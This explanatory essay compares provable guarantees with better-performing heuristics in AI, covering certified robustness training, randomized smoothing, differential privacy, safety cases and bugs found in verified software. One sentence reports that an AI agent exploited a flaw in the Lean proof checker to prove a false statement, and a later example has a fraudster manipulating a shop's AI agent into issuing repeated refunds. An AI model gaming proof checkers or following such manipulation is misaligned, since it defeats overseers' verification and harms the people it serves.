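# When AI developers should prefer certifiable methods to better-performing heuristics

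## What is a certifiable method, and what is a heuristic?

AI developers have two broad ways to establish that a system is safe to use, which are proof and testing. A method is certifiable if someone can prove that a stated property holds for every case in a stated range, given stated assumptions. A heuristic is a method that people trust because it has worked in tests or in use, without a proof that it must work. Where both exist, the heuristic often performs better, and developers then have to decide how much performance to give up for a proof.

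For example, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained pairs of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to examples, to classify images. One pair sorted small colour photographs into ten categories. Changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice can often change such a network's answer. The researchers trained the first network on photographs altered in this way, a technique called adversarial training. They trained the second, which had the same architecture, to imitate the first while also keeping its worst possible outputs within calculable bounds, so that a verifier, a program that looks for proofs about networks, would have a chance of succeeding. No alteration could move any colour value by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255.

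| Share of photographs | Network trained on attacks | Network trained for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 73.55% | 53.69% |
| Correct under a standard battery of attacks | 41.99% | 36.69% |
| Proved correct under every permitted alteration | about 0% | 35.84% |

The first network scores higher on both tests, by almost twenty points on ordinary photographs. Its "about 0%" comes from running the verifier on the first ten photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and proving nothing about any of them. It does not mean that attacks always succeed. So the share of photographs on which the first network withstands every permitted alteration is between roughly zero and 41.99%, compared with between 35.84% and 36.69% for the second. The first network may well be more robust, but these results don't establish that.

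### What a certificate states

A certificate is the proof, or the checked computation, that establishes the property for a particular system. Its content fits a single sentence:

*for every x in S, P(x) holds, provided A.*

Here x is one case, such as one altered version of a photograph. S is the range of cases, in this example all the versions in which no colour value has moved by more than 8 steps. P is the property, such as that the network puts x in the correct category, and A stands for the assumptions. To prove anything about P, someone must first write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The property, range and assumptions together make up the scope of the certificate, and the certificate supports no conclusion outside that scope. It doesn't cover a version in which a colour value has moved by 9 steps, or a slight rotation that moves the colour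 values further than S allows.

A typical S is enormous. Each of these photographs consists of 3,072 colour values, and if each value can shift by up to 8 steps either way, one photograph can have more than 10^3,700 permitted versions. Checking every version would count as a proof, but there are too many to check, so the proof needs some fact that covers them all at once.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain one of the simplest such facts, a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d moves the network's list of category scores by at most L × d, where both distances are Euclidean and L is called the network's Lipschitz constant. Let M be the top score's lead over the runner-up. The difference between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × L × d, so the top category keeps its lead as long as d is smaller than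 M / (√2 × L). With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, no change shorter than about 0.35 can alter the answer. A single run of the network gives M, and dividing M by √2 × L gives the certified distance.

Brau and colleagues point out that certificates of this kind establish that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, a valid certificate means it will make the same mistake for every image in the neighbourhood. Melis and colleagues could count *correct* certified answers because they had the true labels, which nobody has for a new photograph when the network is in use.

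The assumptions are the easiest part of a certificate to overlook. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) examines one of them, that a network computes with exact real numbers. Verifiers prove properties of that idealised network, but the network in use runs on hardware that rounds. In single-precision arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0; in double precision it comes to 1. The researchers built networks whose behaviour changed with such details of the machine they ran on, and every verifier they tested reached wrong conclusions about them.

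*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) lists four conditions that any proof of a deployed program's safety depends on but does not itself establish. The proof checker must accept only real proofs. The mathematical theory must be consistent. The formal definition of "safe" must capture what people mean by the word, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. The first condition has failed in practice. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several faults in its core, one of which an AI agent had exploited to prove a false statement.

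None of this counts specially against certificates. A heuristic rests on assumptions too, and usually nobody has had to write them down.

### Why sound methods are conservative

A verifier is sound if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it also confirms every property that holds. Sound and complete verifiers exist for common kinds of network, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Many practical verifiers are therefore sound but not complete.

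A certifiable method can fail to prove a true statement, as a toy network shows. The network copies an input x into two units, subtracts the second unit from the first, and adds 0.5, so its output is always 0.5. Suppose x can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and we bound the output with interval arithmetic, the technique that Melis and colleagues used in training their second network. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range of 0 to 1 but ignores the fact that the two units are always equal. It therefore gives their difference a range of −1 to 1 and the output a range of −0.5 to 1.5, so it cannot certify that the output is always positive.

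The error is at least in the direction that certification permits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the rule that an approximation used for certification may add states that no real input can produce, but must never leave out a state that a real input can produce. Any state left out might be the failure, so a sound method has to treat whatever it cannot rule out as possible. The result is usually conservative, because the method assumes the worst or gives no credit for strength that may be there, and a missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of danger.

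Attacks make the opposite error from sound verifiers. An attack can miss the flaws in a fragile network, which a sound verifier would never certify. But if an attack run on the real system finds an altered photograph that the network gets wrong, the network is certainly not robust. If the attack finds nothing, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

### Performance and knowledge of performance

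Much confusion about certificates comes from failing to distinguish a system's average performance, its worst-case performance, and what anyone knows about either.

Average performance is the share of ordinary cases that a system gets right. Worst-case performance is how it does on the least favourable case in S, and the two can differ greatly. Zhao attributes this gap to many tiny changes adding up. For example, a score might sum the 3,072 colour values of a photograph, each scaled to run from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 0.01. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which may be more than the winning category's lead. A classifier that pools thousands of weak clues can therefore be very accurate on natural photographs, where errors in the clues tend to cancel, but fail when someone pushes all the clues in the same direction.

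Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier is trivial to certify, because a formula gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, but if that distance is tiny, the certificate guarantees almost nothing. A certifiable model is therefore not necessarily safer. Certification provides a lower bound on worst-case performance, whereas attacks can provide only an upper bound.

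Adversarial training is a heuristic in this sense. During training the developer looks for the most damaging alteration of each example, but the search is approximate, so training minimises an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. According to Brau and colleagues, such defences usually hold up against the known attacks until a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens them. That history is a reason to doubt the next heuristic defence, though it doesn't prove anything about a particular network.

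### Grades of evidence

Between a proof and a single successful trial there are several grades of evidence, and people rely on all of them daily.

1. Deductive proof. In any group of thirteen people at least two share a birth month. Nobody needs to survey groups of thirteen to find out.
2. Statistical guarantee. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters at random can attach a margin of about three percentage points to the result, and about 19 such polls in 20 will land within it. The guarantee is about the procedure over many uses. It cannot reveal whether today's poll is the odd one out.
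3. Rule with a codified margin. A carpenter picks floor joists from a table in a building code. The table calls for more timber than the expected furniture and people require, and the carpenter proves nothing about this particular floor.
4. Qualification test, a prescribed test that a method must pass before a code lets designers use it. Motorcycle helmets go through something similar: samples of a new model must survive a fixed set of impacts before shops may sell it.
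5. Record of use. Villagers walk across a frozen lake every January because nobody has ever fallen through.

The order reflects how far a conclusion extends beyond the cases examined if the assumptions hold, not how trustworthy it is overall. An engineer who proved that ice was safe to walk on by assuming it was as thick as last year would have the highest grade of evidence, but the proof would be a poor reason to walk on the ice.

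Statistical guarantees count as certifiable if P is understood as a property of a rate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a certificate that takes 1,950 runs of the network for each image with a check that takes one. The paper proves a limit on how often, on average over future inputs, the check approves an input whose classification an attacker has flipped. The limit is adjustable and is set here at 5% of the time. The theorem requires the unaltered future inputs to be exchangeable with the sample used to tune the check, which roughly means that only chance decides which inputs landed in the sample. Someone who depends on the answer for one particular image has no guarantee about that image.

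The last three grades are heuristics, though a code can make them disciplined by fixing in advance what counts as passing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks verification methods on a similar scale, from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, standardised tests are at level 2, and tools that automatically generate inputs to make the system fail are at level 4. Strong guarantees begin only at level 8, where a tester who stops after a finite time knows how much of the input space remains uncovered. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure. The scale omits two grades, a codified margin and a record of use, that builders relied on long before they could calculate much.

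### Safety factors and safety cases

A safety factor is the ratio of a design's required strength to its expected load. With a factor of 5, a rope for lifting 200 kg must be able to hold 1,000 kg. The extra strength covers problems such as a weak batch of rope, a heavier load or a calculation error, and nobody has to specify in advance which will occur. Engineers also use the looser term "margin" for the distance between expected conditions and the point of failure, whether or not they express it as a ratio. The certified distance of 0.35 above is also a margin, but it is derived, while people choose a safety factor largely from experience. Choosing a large factor is conservative, but it does not turn a heuristic into a certifiable method, because a hidden flaw could still leave the rope with less than a fifth of its supposed strength.

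A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It insists that engineers should develop the case along with the system, from design to decommissioning. Otherwise the case can decay into "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result or a formal proof, and an argument as the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

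Suppose a factory used the second of the two networks to process images from a camera. The claim might be that sensor noise never changes an answer the factory acts on. The evidence would be a certificate for each image and measurements showing that noise never changes a colour value by more than 8 steps. The argument would have to show that real noise therefore stays inside S, that the factory acts only on certified answers, and that staff inspect everything else. For the first network, the evidence would be attack results and perhaps a trial period, and the argument would have to explain why finding few errors in a search is good reason to believe that few exist.

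## How much performance does a certificate cost?

The network that Melis and colleagues trained to be provably robust was almost twenty percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs than the network they trained on attacks. Other certificates require more computing time or reduce factual knowledge, and rules that restrict what an AI agent may do with untrusted data stop it from completing some tasks that it otherwise could. Whether developers can expect these losses to shrink depends on what causes them. Some arise because the proof methods are too crude to show that a safe system is safe, and interval arithmetic is a clear example.

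### Interval bound propagation, step by step

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a range of inputs through a network one layer at a time. A typical network alternates between two operations. One takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. The other, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

For the weighted sums, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. With weights W and constants b, the new centre and radius are

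*μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,*

where |W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. Suppose a unit computes 2p − 3q + 1, and p and q each lie within 0.1 of 0.5. The centre is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the unit's value lies between 0 and 1. ReLU is simpler. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range is enough, and a range of −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. After the last layer, the verifier compares the lowest possible score of the correct category with the highest possible score of every other. If the correct category still wins, the photograph has its certificate. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

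Each of these steps is exact for a single unit taken alone. Errors enter, as in the earlier example of two equal units, when the calculation combines units that depend on the same input. Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x anywhere between −1 and 1. It computes the absolute value of x, so its output always lies between 0 and 1. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x. Both ranges are −1 to 1.
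2. ReLU turns each range into 0 to 1.
3. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2.

An output of 2 is impossible because x would have to be both 1 and −1, but a developer who relies on these ranges can't certify that the output stays below 1.5.

Splitting the range at zero fixes this. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0 to 1, so the sum is at most 1. The other half works the same way, and together the two calculations prove the claim. Many complete verifiers rely on this kind of splitting. But each unit whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so thirty such units can produce more than a billion. Without splitting, the errors accumulate, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification, notes that the intervals tend to widen as a network gets deeper.

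*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves limits on how well intervals can work, even on networks chosen to suit them. One result concerns nine points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels, where a network must keep each label for every input within 0.5 of its point. Some networks with a single hidden layer satisfy this requirement, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it for any of them. The result for networks of any depth is weaker. With only three points, no network allows intervals to prove every robustness claim that a perfect classifier would satisfy. These results don't measure how much accuracy is lost, and earlier theorems that the paper cites show that deeper networks can approximate functions while keeping their interval bounds tight. The practical question is whether training can find such networks.

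### Training on attacks and training for proof

Adversarial training is the heuristic alternative to certifiable methods. For each photograph in a batch, the training program makes several small changes to the colour values, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the values within a permitted range. It then trains the network on the altered photographs. This search can miss the worst alteration. Gowal and colleagues found an example in a small network that reads handwritten digits. An attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts failed to change the network's reading of an "eight", but an exhaustive search found a permitted alteration that the network read as a "two".

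Certified training replaces the search with interval bounds. It trains the network as though the correct category had its lowest possible score and every other category its highest, and so minimises an overestimate of the worst-case error. The overestimate is crude, but training can change the network into one on which it is accurate. With a permitted change of 8 steps on the colour photographs, interval bounds alone put the worst-case error of Gowal and colleagues' network at no more than 68.44%, and an exact solver, which needs far more computation, lowered this only to 67.96%. At 2 steps, the solver lowered the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%. One pass through the digits took a small network 3.5 seconds with certified training, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

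Training a network for certification can reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the IBP-trained network misclassified 84.04% of unaltered images, compared with 51.52% for adversarial training and 48.84% for ordinary training. The experiment permitted a change of only a single step.

Newer methods compromise by mixing the two kinds of training. Melis and colleagues gave the interval term a weight of α and the remaining weight to imitating the attack-trained network. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, they tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α improved accuracy on unaltered photographs and under attack. It also increased the share of photographs with a certificate, up to a point, after which that share collapsed. A developer who gives the interval term too much weight therefore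 loses both accuracy and certificates.

### How the price grows with the guarantee

The following results are all from Melis and colleagues. Each pair of figures lists the attack-trained network first and the network trained for proof second. The verifier failed on all of the first ten images it tried for every attack-trained network.

| Images and permitted change | Correct when unaltered | Correct under attack | Proved correct (second network) |
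|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 of the brightness range | 99.47% / 99.25% | 98.97% / 98.55% | 98.53% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 of the brightness range | 99.43% / 98.85% | 93.83% / 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Colour photographs, 2 steps of 255 | 88.67% / 79.21% | 72.41% / 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Colour photographs, 8 steps of 255 | 73.55% / 53.69% | 41.99% / 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step of 255 | 46.78% / 40.06% | 33.16% / 31.14% | 28.19% |

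On the colour photographs, making the permitted change four times as large roughly doubles the loss in ordinary accuracy, from 9.5 to 19.9 points. The share of photographs with a certificate also falls, from 65% to 36%. On handwritten digits, certification reduces performance by almost nothing, and at the larger change the provable network does slightly better under attack. Digits are an easy case because the ten shapes differ by much more than the permitted change.

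The accuracy lost by choosing a certifiable network depends on the network it is compared with. In a separate experiment, Melis and colleagues used another attack-trained network that scored 78.95% on unaltered photographs and 42.48% under attack, again at 8 steps. Both scores are higher than those of the first attack-trained network, and the certifiable network scored 25 points lower than this second one on unaltered photographs.

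Certified accuracy has improved since 2018, but much more for the small guarantee than for the large one. At 2 steps, the share of colour photographs that could be certified rose from 50.0% in 2018 (Gowal and colleagues) to 65.1% in 2026. At 8 steps, it rose only from 32.0% to 35.8%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain part of this in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Researchers had usually compared methods at one hand-picked setting each, often with the older methods badly tuned. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched systematically for each method's best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8 steps, plain IBP was still among the best methods when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and all the methods performed about equally well. At 2 steps, the newer methods were clearly ahead.

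The same study found that tuning a method on the images used to report its accuracy, a common practice, inflates results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse. Checking the candidate networks from one method at 2 steps took 1,311 hours of computing time with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing the ranking of trade-offs, so the extra time had added very little.

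A different architecture may help more than a better training recipe. SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes, certifies 40.39% of the photographs at 8 steps and gets 54.84% of unaltered ones right, beating the network of Melis and colleagues on both measures. At 2 steps it falls well behind that network, certifying 56.94% and getting 67.72% of unaltered photographs right. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends designs of this general kind to billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and outperforms earlier ones on nearly every measure of ordinary and certified accuracy.

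### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids following ranges through a network at all. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes a vote. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, states the standard guarantee. The winning category cannot change as long as the input moves by a Euclidean distance of no more than

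*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the network chooses the winning category on a noisy copy. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is about 0.58. The guarantee works because moving the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount, so the new distribution overlaps the old one. If the network classifies nearly all noisy copies of the original input as "cat", a small move cannot bring that share below half.

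Nobody knows p exactly, so the developer estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Li used 200 runs per input and a confidence level of 99.9%, so each calculation has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving too large a distance. Even if all 200 runs agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.966, and with σ = 0.25 the certified distance cannot exceed 0.46. With 100,000 runs, as in some image experiments in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the maximum rises to about 0.95, so 500 times the computation roughly doubles it.

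More noise also raises the ceiling, at the expense of accuracy. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report results for plain smoothing on the same kind of colour photographs:

| Noise σ | Distance 0 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 43.4% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 41.3% | 23.2% |

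Their own design, which adds noise inside a network with limited sensitivity, shifts the trade-off but doesn't remove it. With the lower noise level, it reaches 85.4% at distance 0 and 56.7% at distance 0.5.

These distances aren't directly comparable with steps per colour value. If all 3,072 values in a photograph change by 8 steps, the Euclidean distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Plain smoothing with σ = 0.50 certifies fewer than a tenth of the photographs at that distance, so IBP-based training is the better choice when an attacker can change every value slightly.

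Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that smoothing works with almost any architecture, though an attacker may have altered an input before it was certified. Smoothing still requires special training. Li applied smoothing to two language models of eight billion parameters that sort network traffic into types of attack. When trained without noise, the models reached certified accuracies of 14% to 57% on two datasets. After training on noisy copies, they reached 68% to 100%. On a third dataset, this training failed until Li added more noisy copies.

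### A certificate for privacy

Differential privacy certifies a quite different property. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, including personal information. The certificate limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the formal definition. Let 𝒜 be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's contribution. Then for every set O of possible trained models,

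*Pr[𝒜(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[𝒜(D′) ∈ O] + δ.*

ε limits how much more likely any outcome becomes when the person's data is present. With ε = 2, the factor is at most 7.4. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular text was in the training data could raise that estimate to about 7% after studying the model. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. δ is a small additional probability that this limit does not cover.

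The usual way to obtain the guarantee is to modify each step of training:

1. Calculate separately how each example in the batch would change the network.
2. Clip each of these changes, shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length C.
3. Add the clipped changes together and add random noise with standard deviation σC.
4. Update the network with the noisy result.

Clipping puts a fixed limit on each example's influence, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether that influence was present. Training takes many steps, and software called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε across them. The noise doesn't grow with the batch size, so it has less relative effect in a larger batch.

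Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy, using about 518,000 text sequences in each batch, 100,000 updates and 2,048 specialised chips (VaultGemma Team, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The certificate has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (word pieces), so information that recurs in many sequences has weaker protection. The team compared the model with a Gemma 3 model of similar size, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

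| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

The team concludes that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

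Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured a more worrying cost, the loss of factual accuracy. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked automatically what share of the individual claims the real articles supported. On scientific topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before any of those articles existed. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and Gemma 3 scored 51.9%.

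Ramesh and colleagues found that when a private model has failed to learn something, it tends to fill the gap with something false rather than leave it out. Noise in training spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, and some of the probability goes to wrong answers. The effect was smaller when they applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised an older model's score from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, so the model appears to have gained nothing at the stricter setting. Applying privacy only to fine-tuning also leaves the original training data outside the certificate.

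The heuristic alternatives reduce performance much less. Developers filter personal information out of the training data, delete duplicate passages, which models are especially likely to memorise, and block outputs that match training text. Each method has obvious gaps. For instance, an output filter that looks for exact matches will miss lightly reworded text. The VaultGemma Team tested memorisation by giving models the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether they continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even allowing for small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did, but the rate fell from one generation to the next as Google changed the models' architecture and training recipe.

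That decline is evidence that the heuristics work, though only against this one method of extraction. Neither paper measures how much deduplication or output filtering alone would achieve on a model like VaultGemma. Researchers therefore know fairly precisely how much performance a model loses in exchange for the privacy certificate, but not how much more protection the certificate provides than a careful set of heuristics.

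### Which costs research has reduced

Certification sacrifices more performance when bounds are loose, when networks are trained to be easy to verify, and when the certified property itself conflicts with accuracy. Researchers have made the most progress on loose bounds, at least for networks trained to be certified. For the certifiable networks of Melis and colleagues, even a perfect verifier could add less than one percentage point to the certified share at 8 steps, and at most 3.3 points at 2 steps. But for the attack-trained networks, the bounds are still far too loose to be useful.

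In privacy, better accounting methods have tightened the calculation of ε. But the standard definition still makes the conservative assumption that an attacker sees every noisy update, even though a developer may publish only the finished model. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that under this assumption, for one pass through the data in M updates, either the noise σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the attacker has a substantial advantage. With 1,000 updates, the minimum σ is 0.27. Below that, an attacker can tell whether a given example was in the data with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a million updates, the minimum is still 0.19.

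In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, even this minimum noise substantially reduced accuracy. They attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, which suggests that a more realistic attacker model could reduce the loss of accuracy. Very large batches, like VaultGemma's, can also reduce the effect of the noise if the developer has enough data and computing power.

Progress on training has been uneven. At 2 steps, the method of Melis and colleagues beats well-tuned plain IBP by 11.7 points on unaltered photographs and 9.1 points on certified ones. At 8 steps, the gains are 5.2 and 0.6 points. For private language models, McKenna and colleagues found that developers had been wasting much of their computation by copying settings from ordinary training. For a given amount of computation, the best private model is usually at most a tenth the size of the best ordinary one. Choosing the right model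 size, batch size and number of updates reduces the computation needed by a factor of 5 to 100. Once those settings are right, extra computation may achieve almost nothing without more data or a larger ε.

The conflict between robustness and accuracy is the hardest to measure. Attack-trained networks have no certificate, yet their accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 88.67% to 73.55% as the permitted change in training grows from 2 steps to 8. So robustness itself seems to reduce accuracy, at least with current methods. How much of the certified network's further twenty-point drop comes from the need for proof depends on how robust the attack-trained network is, which is unknown. If it withstands every permitted alteration on about 42% of photographs, as the attacks suggest, then a network can be that robust without losing the twenty points, and the loss comes from making robustness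 provable. If a better attack would cut that figure to 20%, then part of the drop comes from real robustness that the attack-trained network lacks.

Private training can keep a model from learning rare facts about the world as well as secrets about individuals. Either may appear in only one or two sequences, and clipping and noise suppress both. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated some more often than others. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The dataset was tiny, so these thresholds don't carry over to a model like VaultGemma, which did learn some trivia at ε = 2. A tighter proof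 still wouldn't separate the rare facts worth learning from the secrets. Developers can add more sources that repeat the facts they want, or train separately on text they are confident is public and leave it outside the guarantee.

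## What can be certified in a frontier AI system, and what does the certificate leave out?

A deployed AI system includes much more than a neural network. Suppose a shop uses a frontier model, one of the most capable available, to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Ordinary software delivers the emails and sends the payments, and access rules determine what the model may do with the shop's accounts. The model learned from data that may include private text. It reads messages and photographs that a fraudster may have altered, and it writes replies on any subject a customer raises. As of late 2026, some of these parts have certificates as strong as proofs about whole programs, while others have none.

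| Part of the system | Examples of existing certificates | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | An operating-system kernel, most of a compiler, distributed data stores of 20,000 to 54,000 lines | Hardware, unverified libraries, requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Access rules | An engine that decides whether to allow each request | Whether the rules are sensible |
| Training privacy | A language model with one billion parameters, at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens | Facts that recur in many sequences, and anything the model reads after training |
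| The network's answers on bounded inputs | Image classifiers, and language models with eight billion parameters that sort network traffic | Larger or different changes, and whether the answer is right |
| Open-ended behaviour | None | Everything |

Access rules are well suited to proof because someone has already had to write them precisely. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?*, an overview of verified software, lists Amazon's Cedar as a production-grade example of a verified engine for such rules. A certificate for such an engine can establish that the engine allows a refund only when the rules do. But if the rules allow any refund below £100, a fraudster may persuade the model to issue twenty refunds of £95. A daily cap would stop this, but only if someone thinks to add it to the rules.

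*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying what language-model agents plan to do, finds that only runtime monitoring has a demonstrated production deployment. In this approach, a program checks each action just before the agent takes it. The guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that handled transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents completing the task safely.

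VaultGemma's privacy certificate, listed in the table, covers only the text Google trained the model on. The shop's model could read a customer's address during use and later reveal it to someone else without violating this kind of guarantee.

How much can be certified about the network's answers depends on the method. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully. That is fair for methods that trace calculations through the weights. Randomized smoothing avoids that tracing, so Li could use it to certify the language models in the table. But those models choose from a fixed list of traffic types, whereas the shop's model can write anything.

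Text also lacks a good measure of how small a change is. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its colours shift slightly, but adding the word "not" to an email can reverse its meaning. A model certified to keep the same output after any one-word edit would make mistakes, because some of those edits change what the correct output is.

No published certificate covers the open-ended behaviour of a frontier model. Before trying to prove that the shop's model never helps a fraudster, someone would have to define what counts as help for every email that anyone might send.

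### Defects in verified software

Software has the longest record of what goes wrong after somebody has proved a system correct. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a fault in it can silently change what a program does. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years generating random programs, translating each with several compilers and comparing the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

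One of the eleven compilers was CompCert, whose middle stages carry a computer-checked proof that translation preserves a program's behaviour. The researchers found six bugs in its front end that produced wrong code. The front end reads the source code and had no proof at the time. In one case it treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1, because it compared them as unsigned numbers. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, but a later tool in the chain caught them. The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle stages after testing that used about six years of processor time. Most of the bugs they found in GCC, a widely used compiler without a proof, were in the corresponding stages.

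Testing also greatly improved LLVM, a compiler that had no proof. Version 1.9 mistranslated about 0.2% of a million random programs. By version 2.8, after its developers had fixed dozens of the reported bugs, the rate was about 0.0002%. That rate applies only to programs like the ones tested, which never include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. CompCert's proof doesn't depend on a selection of test programs.

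*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol faults.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One server was written as if a single network read would always return a customer's whole request, so it crashed when only part had arrived. Another accepted duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could cause the tools to approve incorrect programs. The other two bugs were in the specifications. The faulty components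 were typically a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test only what the proofs did not cover, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

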